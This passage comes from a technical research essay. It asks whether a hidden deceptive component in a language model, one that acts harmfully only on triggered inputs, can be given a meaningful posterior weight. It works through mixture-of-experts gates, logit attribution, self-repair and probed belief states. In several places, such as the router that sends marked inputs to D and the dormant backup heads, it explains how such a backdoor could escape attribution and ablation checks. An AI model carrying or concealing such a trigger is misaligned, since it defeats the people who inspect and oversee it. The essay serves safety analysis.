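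If H and D were two of these models, the system would be the version of Network A that conditions on its own actions, because the text it conditions on would include its own words. The weight would be on a hypothesis about the source of the current text, and each new conversation would start again from the prior.

Two related systems each lack one part of a Bayesian mixture, which averages the experts' output probabilities using posterior weights. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) averages output probabilities, but takes the weights from the similarity between the text and clusters of training documents, so likelihood ratios don't determine them. *DEMix Layers* (2021) computes Bayesian domain weights, but uses them to average hidden vectors inside the network. Current large models also average hidden vectors, but without Bayesian weights.

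### Inside a sparse layer

In a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, a set of small feedforward blocks replaces the single feedforward block in some or all layers. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, and Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, describe the usual procedure. For each token, the layer goes through five steps:

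1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, for example 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01 for four experts.
3. The layer keeps the K largest probabilities, here 0.50 and 0.30 with K = 2, and sets the others to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which gives gates of 0.625 and 0.375.
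5. It runs the selected experts, multiplies each one's output vector by its gate, and adds the results to the residual stream.

Li and Wicker describe a version without the fourth step, in which the gates of the selected experts add up to less than 1.

If D were the fourth expert in this example, its weight would be exactly zero, because the program never runs it. The third step can remove a lot of probability. Brogueira and colleagues trained language models with a billion parameters, 27 experts in each mixture layer and K = 2. On average, the softmax router gave 66% of its probability to experts that the layer then discarded. Replacing the softmax with each of three other functions cut this share to 46%, 25% and 15%, but all four models predicted held-out text almost equally well, with log losses between 3.23 and 3.24.

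The discarded probabilities don't behave like weights of useful hypotheses either. In a true mixture, restoring discarded components moves the prediction towards the full average. But when Brogueira and colleagues ran the softmax model with eight experts per token, instead of the two used in training, its loss rose by 0.58. The six extra experts added vectors that the rest of the network was not adapted to.

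The fifth step matters most for the argument about deception, because averaging vectors is different from averaging probabilities. Suppose, as the simplest case, that the experts' vectors set the logits directly. On a marked input, H then produces a logit difference of −13.8 between the harmful and the harmless action, which corresponds to one in a million. D produces +4.6, which corresponds to 0.99. With gates of 0.99 and 0.01, the average difference is −13.6, and the chance of harm is 1.2 in a million instead of 0.0099. To reproduce Network A's 0.0099, D would need a gate of 0.5. (Averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, with the gates as exponents.)

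In this case a small gate overstates the danger, but it can also understate it, because expert vectors have no fixed length. If D's vector has 1,000 units in some direction, a gate of 0.01 still adds 10 units to the residual stream. A later layer could switch fully to the harmful action if it receives more than 5 units, so a gate of 0.01 puts no limit on the chance of harm.

Adding vectors also brings back the coupling that Jacobs and colleagues removed, since the best output for one expert again depends on what the other selected experts add. Such an expert can't be a complete hypothesis, because it turns one vector into another and assigns no probabilities to text. It also may not have a single recognisable function. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains routing decisions through combinations of features, because no single concept captures what one expert does.

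Finally, each layer has its own router, which computes new gates for every token. The billion-parameter models have four mixture layers, so a reply of 100 tokens involves 400 sets of gates. With 351 possible pairs of experts in each layer, a token can take about 15 billion different routes through the network. Expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next. The architecture doesn't determine which routes count as D or how to combine their gates, so an observer would have to choose both to obtain one weight for D.

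### Load balancing

Routers tend to send most tokens to a few favourite experts, which leaves the others with little training and wastes hardware. Developers usually counter this with an extra training loss. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) writes out the common version, which is proportional to

n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is its average router probability. Training treats each fᵢ as fixed and lowers the probabilities of the busiest experts. Equal use gives a value of 1. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) proves for a closely related loss, which penalises the squares of the average probabilities, that equal shares are the only minimum.

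If Network A learned its gates with the balancing loss added, gates of 0.99 and 0.01 would give that loss a value of about 1.96. H and D predict every training example equally well, so the ordinary loss would not affect the gates, and the balancing loss alone would move them to an average of 0.5 each. If the gates were 0.5 on every input, the chance of harm on a marked input would rise from 0.0099 to 0.495, even though no training example had favoured D.

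The balancing loss acts only on averages over a batch of tokens, so the gates for individual tokens can still be very one-sided, as Xu and colleagues point out: one expert could have a gate of 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. When the prediction loss favours specialised experts, it conflicts with the balancing loss, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strong balancing term interferes directly with learning to predict text. Each expert has a vector in the router, and the score in the first step depends on how well the token's vector matches it. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) measured a side effect of the balancing loss, which made these router vectors nearly three times more similar to each other than in a model balanced by another method.

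That other method adds a bias to each expert's score before the selection. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the bias of an overloaded expert goes down a little after each batch, and the bias of an underused one goes up. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that this avoids disturbing the training gradients. The rule would be absurd for posterior weights, however, because heavy use of a hypothesis would make it less probable.

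### Routers with a Bayesian reading

Several recent papers use real probability distributions for routing. Whether any of these distributions gives a posterior weight for a deceptive hypothesis depends on what the distribution is over.

Li and Wicker replace the router's fixed scores with a normal distribution over scores. A small network computes the distribution's centre and spread for each token. The program draws several sets of scores, converts each set to probabilities, averages the probabilities and picks the experts with the highest averages. A simpler variant learns how much randomness to use in choosing the experts for each token. They fine-tuned three models with 2.7 to 16 billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

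| Model | Calibration error, standard router | Calibration error, distribution over scores | Accuracy, standard router | Accuracy, distribution over scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.252 | 0.015 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen | 0.127 | 0.014 | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.168 | 0.054 | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The spread of Granite's scores also helped to detect questions from unfamiliar datasets. Its detection score was 0.749, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.652 for the evenness of the ordinary router's probabilities.

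These are large gains in reliability, but the distribution is over a token's scores and, through them, the experts chosen for that token. Its prior is centred on the scores the trained router produced. Li and Wicker also compared methods that place a distribution over the router's parameters. One of these, which randomly switches off parts of the router, reached a calibration error of 0.037 on Granite. Neither kind of distribution measures the probability that one complete policy, rather than another, accounts for the training data. The method would also give little warning of D if the router were confident on marked inputs. Li and Wicker say that it does not, on its own, prevent triggered backdoors in experts or routers.

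They suggest that load balancing can be seen as an implicit prior that favours equal use of the experts. This interpretation fits a prior about which expert should process a token, because that prior applies anew to each token. A prior about a hypothesis would count only once, so growing evidence could outweigh it, whereas a balancing loss keeps the same strength relative to the prediction loss however many examples training adds.

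Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, go further and derive a gate that is an exact posterior. Each expert has a set of directions, and its gate grows with the part of the token's vector that lies along them. They assume a probability distribution over token vectors for each expert and choose the prior so that the normalizing constants cancel. Bayes's rule then gives exactly their gate. Xu, Jordan and Hinton had used the same idea in an early mixture of experts. But the only evidence in this calculation is the input vector, so an expert's weight doesn't depend on how well it predicts the output.

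Any gate whose values are non-negative and sum to 1 can be read as a posterior over the experts. For any distribution p(x) over inputs, if expert i's prior is its average gate value and its likelihood for input x is gᵢ(x)p(x) divided by that average, Bayes's rule gives gᵢ(x) as the posterior. A Bayesian reading of a gate is therefore informative only if the prior and the likelihoods can be justified independently of the gate.

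*On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) belongs to an older line of work that computes a posterior over all the parameters of the router and the experts together. Each setting of these parameters is a hypothesis in the full sense, because it is a complete rule for predicting outputs. But every hypothesis includes all the experts, so a single expert like D gets no posterior weight of its own.

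Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, take a less formal approach to uncertainty about routing. They trained up to 32 routers together with the experts and averaged the routers' gates. On three of four small tasks, more routers lowered the loss on held-out data, by about 10% at best and with little improvement beyond 16 routers. Because the routers differ in how they combine the experts, averaging them gives a gate based on more information, but it doesn't change what the gate measures.

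### Gates against the six conditions

The table compares three kinds of weight: the original gates, the domain weights in *Branch-Train-Merge*, and the gates of a sparse layer.

| Condition | Original gate | Domain weight | Sparse gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-negative, sum to 1 | Yes | Yes | For one token in one layer, if renormalised |
| 2. Output is the weighted average of probabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
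| 3. Evidence acts through likelihood ratios | Only in the responsibility, for one case | Yes, within the current text | No |
| 4. Changes have the predicted effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Components specified without the weights | Yes | Yes | Only as parts of a network, not as hypotheses |
| 6. Division unique enough | Yes, given the architecture | Yes, given the domains | No |

The fourth condition can be tested directly. Doubling D's weight in Network A doubles the chance of harm on a marked input. In the simple example where the experts' vectors set the logits, the same change raises the chance only from 1.20 to 1.45 in a million. The sparse gate affects the output, but the mixture formula gives the wrong size for the effect.

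The sixth condition fails because only the product of a gate and a vector reaches the residual stream. A vector of length 100 with a gate of 0.01 has the same effect as a vector of length 2 in the same direction with a gate of 0.5. One could therefore rewrite the router and the experts together to change D's gate from 0.01 to 0.5 without changing any of the network's outputs.

A sparse layer is much better suited to building Network B. With K = 1, a router could select D on marked inputs and H on all others. D's gate would then be 0 throughout training and 1 when it did harm, and would give a small number only when averaged over many inputs. But an expert that the router never selects gets no training from the prediction loss, so D would have to learn its behaviour while processing other inputs. Load balancing makes this easier because it steers tokens towards underused experts.

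## Contributions to the logits

Most parts of a transformer have no gate, but the residual stream is a running sum, so each logit can be split into one contribution from each attention or feedforward block. If D were one of these blocks, its contribution to the logits would be another candidate for its posterior weight.

### Splitting a logit

An attention block splits further into heads, which run in parallel and each add a vector of their own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They leave out a step that most current models include. Before the last matrix, the network divides the residual stream by its root-mean-square size, ρ, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The contribution of component i to the logit of token t is then

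(cᵢ · vₜ) / ρ

where cᵢ is the vector that the component added and vₜ is the token's column in the last matrix, with the learned constants multiplied in. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. The contributions add up to the logit only while ρ keeps its value from that run, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*.

This restriction matters when someone removes a component. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, one component adds (2, 0), another adds (2, 1), and the logit depends only on the first number. Then ρ is 2.92, each component contributes 0.69, and the logit is 1.37. Without the first component, ρ falls to 1.58 and the logit is 1.26, which is only 0.11 lower even though that component contributed half of the original logit.

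Within a single run, the logits can be split accurately into contributions from the model's components. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B twelve sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, then a new sentence to label. On average, the correct label's logit was 0.68 higher than the other's. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 to this margin, attention in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late feedforward blocks −0.11. The contributions of all components added up to within about 0.05 of the model's actual margin.

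### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Because e raised to a sum is a product, the softmax turns added logits into multiplied probabilities. If one component alone would give output y the probability p₁(y), and another alone would give it p₂(y), then together they give

P(y) = p₁(y) × p₂(y) / Z

where Z is the total of these products over all outputs. Geoffrey Hinton named this combination a product of experts. If the network first multiplies each component's logits by a weight, the weight becomes an exponent:

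P(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ / Z

Statisticians call this version a logarithmic opinion pool. Genest and Zidek discuss it in their review of ways to combine several experts' probabilities.

Averaging the logits of H and D with gates of 0.99 and 0.01, as in the simple sparse layer above, was a pool of this kind. On a marked input its products are

harmful: 0.000001^0.99 × 0.99^0.01 ≈ 0.00000115

harmless: 0.999999^0.99 × 0.01^0.01 ≈ 0.955

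Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the 1.2 in a million found earlier. The table also compares multiplying with averaging at other weights.

| Weight on D | Chance of harm if the network averages | Chance of harm if it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.0000063 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.0099 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Multiplying keeps the chance of harm very low until D's weight approaches 0.75, where D's support for the harmful action balances H's much stronger opposition. (Equal exponents happen to give about 0.0099, the same as Network A.) Logit contributions therefore fail the second condition, that the output be a weighted average of the components' probabilities.

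Multiplying also gives up the attractive guarantee that a mixture's log loss never exceeds any component's loss plus −ln of that component's weight. Suppose the harmful action occurs on a marked input, so D was right. The mixture's log loss is 4.6, which is D's own loss plus −ln 0.01, while the pool's is 13.6. The pool's loss never exceeds the weighted average of its components' losses, a guarantee Veselý and Jitaru use for their classifiers. Here that average is 13.7, so the guarantee is very weak when the component that was right has a small weight.

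In a transformer, the exponents don't have to add up to 1 either, because a plain sum of logits gives every component an exponent of 1. H's log-odds of −13.8 and D's +4.6 then add up to −9.2, which makes the chance of harm about 0.0001.

### Vetoes and overrides

If one component of a product gives y a probability of zero, the product is zero whatever the other components give. In a mixture, the other components would still contribute their shares of y's probability. H's probability of one in a million for harm nearly rules it out, because D would need log-odds of +13.8 to make harm as likely as not.

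*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a milder veto in a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. According to the paper, some attention heads each specialise in one group of rows, columns or boxes, and lower the logit of a digit that already appears there. One head lowered the logit by 1.43 and another by 1.69, which divides the digit's odds by about four and five respectively. Three such constraints, one each for the row, the column and the box, would together divide the odds by about 100.

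A veto by H protects against D only if H is more confident than D, and nothing limits D's confidence. Suppose D contributes 0 on every unmarked input and +30 on every marked one. Its average contribution after release is 0.003. But on a marked input the log-odds of harm are −13.8 + 30 = 16.2, so harm is almost certain, whereas a mixture weight of 0.003 would have kept the chance of harm to about 0.003. The final normalisation limits the total logit, because it fixes the size of the vector that the last matrix receives, but a single contribution can still be arbitrarily large because contributions from different components can cancel.

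A single block can contribute a lot to a logit. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that forbade a word the model would otherwise very probably have produced. In layer 27, the feedforward block contributed 9.7 to the word's logit when the model avoided the word and 12.4 when it failed to. Attention in the same layer contributed −1.2 and −0.8 respectively. A contribution of 12.4 multiplies the word's odds by about 240,000 relative to a word whose logit the block doesn't change.

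### Negative contributions and common shifts

If the block added 12.4 to the logit of every word in the vocabulary, the output probabilities would not change, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. So a contribution has to be measured as a difference. Gao and Gao compare two labels, while McGrath and colleagues subtract the average over the vocabulary.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the components that contributed most to a predicted token and measured the damage both by the token's raw logit and by its lead over the strongest competing token. In some models the two measures disagreed about the direction of the effect up to 45% of the time. Removing components lowers ρ, which inflates all the remaining logits together and can hide the damage in the raw logit.

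Differences between logits still don't divide into shares, because some contributions are negative. The three groups of components in Gao and Gao's example supplied 97%, 21% and −16% of the margin. Smaller parts, such as single feedforward units, cancel each other much more. Oskin found that, across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. In his main model, which has the design of GPT-2 small, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 were needed to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values.

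The first condition requires weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Dividing each contribution's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values would meet this condition but would lose the sign of each contribution. The resulting weights also differ greatly from shares of the net total. In Oskin's main model, the opposing contributions were about 20 times the net total, so a component that supplied 1% of the net would supply only about 0.02% of the absolute total.

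### Effects through later layers

Direct attribution measures only what a component writes directly to the output. In Gao and Gao's experiment, heads called readers find the example sentences most like the new one and copy their labels. Most readers are in the nine layers whose attention directly contributed 0.14 to the margin, yet removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74.

To trace the difference, Gao and Gao replaced these readers' outputs with those from a matching prompt with altered examples, which lowered the margin by 1.08. The drop was only 0.39 when they also held the inputs of the late attention and feedforward blocks at their original values, so just over a third of the effect went directly to the logits and the rest passed through later blocks. The gap between direct and full effects is a particular problem for heads in early layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies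 Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tries to correct for it with a "tuned lens", a trained map from each layer's vectors to the final output.

Later layers can also erase what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a case of this in a four-layer transformer and warns that it can make attribution misleading. The paper recommends swapping in activations from other prompts in addition to attribution, because this captures indirect effects.

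Such erasure now looks routine. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. If the two vectors are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. Part of D's contribution could therefore be gone one layer later, while the attribution would still count all of it under D and the correction under another component.

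### Self-repair

When Oskin removed the top components from his main model, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the amount they had contributed. If logit contributions predicted the effect of removal, it should have fallen by the full amount.

McGrath and colleagues studied this shortfall in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top token's logit. Late feedforward blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. They called the takeover by later attention layers the Hydra effect. Such compensation is now usually called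 self-repair. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts at random, so training with missing parts could not explain the result.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and tested the models on ordinary text. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than replacing the head's lost contribution. The change in ρ alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. Some of the remaining repair came from a few neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's output and cancelled less after the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

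Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts are already at work before anyone removes anything. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activity in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement. Of the 81 later units they tracked, 68 changed their effect on the verdict roughly linearly, and 52 of those worked against the signal. A unit that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat at first and then risen. The change in ρ explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

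There is also evidence that some parts of a network matter only after others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known case in GPT-2 small, where the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for this answer, but removing them lowers the correct name's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their individual effects.

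Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements of single parts in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part. On this task, the best score based on the intact network separated backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's importance before and after removing the main heads raised the accuracy to 0.941. Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit and found that seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed a straight line. This supports their account for most of those heads, and they accept that dormant parts may exist elsewhere.

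Either mechanism would make D's contribution a poor predictor of the effect of removing D. If D contributes 4.6 to the log-odds of harm and a later unit always cancels 70% of that, removing D would lower the log-odds by only 1.4. Removing D might change almost nothing if a dormant backup, another deceptive component that had contributed nothing until then, took its place. Contributions therefore fail the fourth condition, which requires changes to have the effect the mixture formula predicts.

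### When a contribution is evidence

Bayes's rule also becomes a sum when written in logarithms. If several clues bear on whether the output will be y or y′, and the clues are independent of each other once the output is given, then

log-odds of y against y′ = prior log-odds + ln [P(clue 1 | y) / P(clue 1 | y′)] + ln [P(clue 2 | y) / P(clue 2 | y′)] + …

We can read a component's contribution to the difference between two logits as one of these terms if the network's probabilities are accurate, the component responds to a clue independent of those that other components use, and no later part of the network changes the contribution.

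Elhage and colleagues describe a similar case. A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone, and its best logits are the log-probabilities of each possible successor. Adding one attention layer turns it into what they call an "ensemble" of this simple model and several others that each also use an earlier token. The ensemble adds logits, so it is a product rather than a mixture. Its terms are also no longer separate pieces of evidence. The direct path from the current token no longer matches the successor statistics exactly, because other parts of the model already predict some of them.

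Training fits only the sum of the components' contributions, so two components that respond to the same clue, worth 1.1, might contribute 0.55 each, or 2 and −0.9. Some components mainly correct others. Gao and Gao found 24 heads that lower the logit of the most recently shown label, which offsets a bias towards recent examples in the readers. Removing these heads raised the average margin by 1.39, but their contribution is not evidence about the sentence being labelled.

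Even when a contribution works as evidence, it is evidence about the next output. It measures how much some clue in the current input favours the harmful action over the harmless one, whereas the third condition concerns how well H and D have predicted the data so far. After a demonstration of harmless behaviour on a marked input, D's contribution to the logits on the next marked input stays the same unless training changes the parameters or the demonstration is part of the input.

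The toy networks show that a hypothesis's contribution to the logits is only loosely related to its weight. On a marked input, the log-odds of harm are −13.8 for H alone, −4.6 for Network A and +4.6 for Network B. If we attribute the −13.8 to H, D's contribution is 9.2 in A and 18.4 in B, so it only doubles while the chance of harm rises a hundredfold. Halving D's weight in A would halve the chance of harm but lower D's contribution by just 0.7. On unmarked inputs, D's contribution is zero in both networks.

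The fifth condition requires components that one can specify without their weights. Heads and blocks meet it as parts of a network, but a head is not a complete policy, and several heads may share one function. In Gao and Gao's experiment, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 to the margin. When they changed the examples so that the other label became correct, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the margin, and 46 accounted for 80%.

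If D were spread over many parts in this way, an observer would have to choose which ones to count, and the sixth condition requires that choice to be reasonably unique. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could produce a prediction when all other components at that position were set to zero. In his main model, the median set had eight of the 46,080 components. But when he ran the search from two different starting points, a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common. An observer looking for the parts of D could likewise find two separate sets, each sufficient for the harmful action and each with its own total contribution.

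## Beliefs read from activations

A component's output changes from input to input, as does the activation along any direction in the residual stream. A network might have a direction that represents a hypothesis, with an activation that tracks how probable the hypothesis is. In small transformers for which researchers can calculate the correct posterior, activations encode it, sometimes very accurately. Whether such an activation could be the weight of D depends on what the probability is about.

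### Posteriors in a triangle

A hidden Markov process moves between states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the current state from them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes. One of them, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

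An observer who knows these rules can apply Bayes's rule after every token:

| Tokens seen | Probability of state A | Probability of state B | Probability of state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Each row is a point in a triangle, the simplex for three states. A corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. Plotting the posteriors for all possible sequences gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

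The transformer saw only tokens and learned only to predict the next one. Shai and colleagues then recorded its residual stream, which has 64 numbers per position, and used linear regression to find a matrix W and a constant vector c for which

posterior ≈ Wa + c

where a is the vector of activations. The points that this formula produced reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training, which rules out an effect of the architecture alone. A regression fitted to 20% of the cases worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

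In Mess3, the posterior can also be calculated from the next-token probabilities, so the fractal might only have shown the network's predictions. A second process separates posteriors from predictions. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different posteriors, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct posteriors (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole posterior, so the regression needed the activations of all layers together.

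Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used these posteriors. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a transformer trained on the outputs of two agents that respond to each other. The transformer represented a posterior about each agent's hidden state in a separate part of the residual stream, much as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had described for sources that don't interact. Replacing the posterior about one agent with one from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the old predictions and those that Bayes's rule gives for the new posterior. Blends of the old and new posteriors gave intermediate predictions. This case meets the fourth condition, because changing the quantity changed the output as the formula predicts. Some other processes responded less well.

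### Exact filtering with attention

Filtering means updating the posterior over a hidden state as each token arrives. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, gave a transformer with 2.68 million parameters a harder version of this task. Every sequence came from a new process with five states and five symbols, so the network couldn't memorise one set of rules. Each sequence began with a description of its process's probabilities.

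They compared the network's uncertainty, measured in bits, with the exact Bayesian value at each position. On sequences with 20 predictions, the length used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 predictions and 0.029 at 50. A network of the same size without attention was off by about 0.4 bits at every length. Since two different distributions can have the same uncertainty, they also compared the full distributions and found nearly perfect agreement. Transformers don't always reach this accuracy. Another one, trained for a comparison between architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits.

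Attention was essential for long sequences. A version with no attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 predictions, but 1.79 bits at 50. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that attention retrieves the information needed for each update, while the feedforward blocks do most of the arithmetic.

Another of their tasks resembles a mixture of complete hypotheses. Each sequence has its own hidden one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, revealed one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible mappings. Each revealed pair rules out every mapping that disagrees with it, and after k pairs the remaining 20 − k outputs are equally likely for the next input. The transformer's uncertainty matched the exact value to within 0.003 bits.

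This network behaves almost exactly like a Bayesian mixture, yet with 2.67 million parameters it can't store a separate weight for each mapping. It doesn't need those weights, because the outputs already used are enough to calculate the prediction. After 10 pairs, each surviving mapping has a posterior weight of one in 3,628,800, but no activation has to equal that number. So a network can match a mixture's predictions without containing a separate component for each hypothesis.

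### Posteriors in language models

Large language models can infer processes like these from a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The task requires inferring both which process is producing the letters and which hidden state it is in. Once the models' predictions had settled, a linear map from the activations at the best layer recovered the posterior over hidden states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

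Inserting a different posterior in the last third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards the predictions that posterior implied. Inserting random posteriors didn't have this effect. When Balcells and colleagues changed the posterior in earlier layers, later layers often restored the original, another case of self-repair. However, the posterior determines the next-token probabilities, so the part of it that carries those probabilities could account for the whole effect on the output.

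The models' outputs also didn't make full use of the information in the activations. For most combinations of model and process, a trained map from an intermediate layer predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. A researcher who read a posterior from that layer would get a more accurate probability than the one behind the model's output, so even a nearly perfect reading of an activation may not give the weight that governs the output.

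The posterior is much harder to recover accurately when a network is trained on ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while steering it in one of eight directions, by adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear map from the transformer's activations recovered the correct posterior over the eight directions with an R² of only 0.49. The direction with the highest recovered probability was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer.

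The same map fitted to a control network reached 0.41. That network was trained on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven, so it had not learned the ring. Most of the 0.49 could therefore come from recognising the direction in recent words, without using the correct rule for how it changes. A good fit to a posterior is weak evidence that a network follows the rule that produced the posterior.

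### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the Bayesian account to personas. Let c be a persona and c′ everything else the model might express. Bayes's rule then gives

log-odds of c = prior log-odds of c + ln [P(prompt | c) / P(prompt | c′)]

They assume that the log-odds increase linearly with β, the strength of the activation along the persona's direction, so the log-odds are aβ + b, where a and b are constants. Steering adds m times the direction's vector and so adds a·m to the log-odds. Because this amount doesn't depend on the prompt, they treat it as a change in the prior.

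A persona with a probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Steering that adds 4.6 brings the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 50%. Adding another 4.6 raises the probability to 99%. But for a persona that starts at 0.01%, the first 4.6 raises the probability only to about 1%. The same intervention can therefore look negligible or dramatic depending on the starting probability.

The prompts in their experiments contained N earlier questions with answers in the persona's style. The complete formula is

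log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1 − α)

Here b is the log-odds without steering or examples, while γ and α describe how quickly evidence from the examples accumulates.

To test it, Bigelow and colleagues used five questionnaires, one each for a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 statements to accept or reject, half of which the persona would accept. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for answers that fit the persona and answers that don't. They tried 29 steering strengths and 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts.

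They fitted the formula's four constants separately for each model and questionnaire. In each of ten rounds of cross-validation, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted their results from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It fell to 0.87 on personas that a model expresses readily anyway, such as one with an interest in science.

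This is a strong result for a formula with four constants. But the left-out strengths usually lay between strengths used in the fit, so the test was mostly of interpolation. Many of the probabilities were also close to 1, because the models adopted the personas after relatively few examples. A high correlation over the whole range doesn't show that the formula is accurate near 1%, where an error of one percentage point would matter most for D.

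Evidence also accumulates more slowly than Bayes's rule would suggest for independent examples. Suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log-odds. The first example then adds 1, and the hundredth adds about 0.05. A persona that starts at log-odds of −4.6 needs about 21 examples to reach 50%, where the log-odds are 0. Steering that adds 2.3 halves the distance to 0 and reduces the number of examples to about 5. If every example added the same amount, halving the distance would only halve the number. The third condition holds exactly only if later examples really are less informative to the degree that √N implies.

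### Is the persona's weight changing?

The smooth rise with steering strength may have a simpler explanation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities. For two possible answers, this adds a constant to the log-odds of one answer, which doesn't require a posterior over personas.

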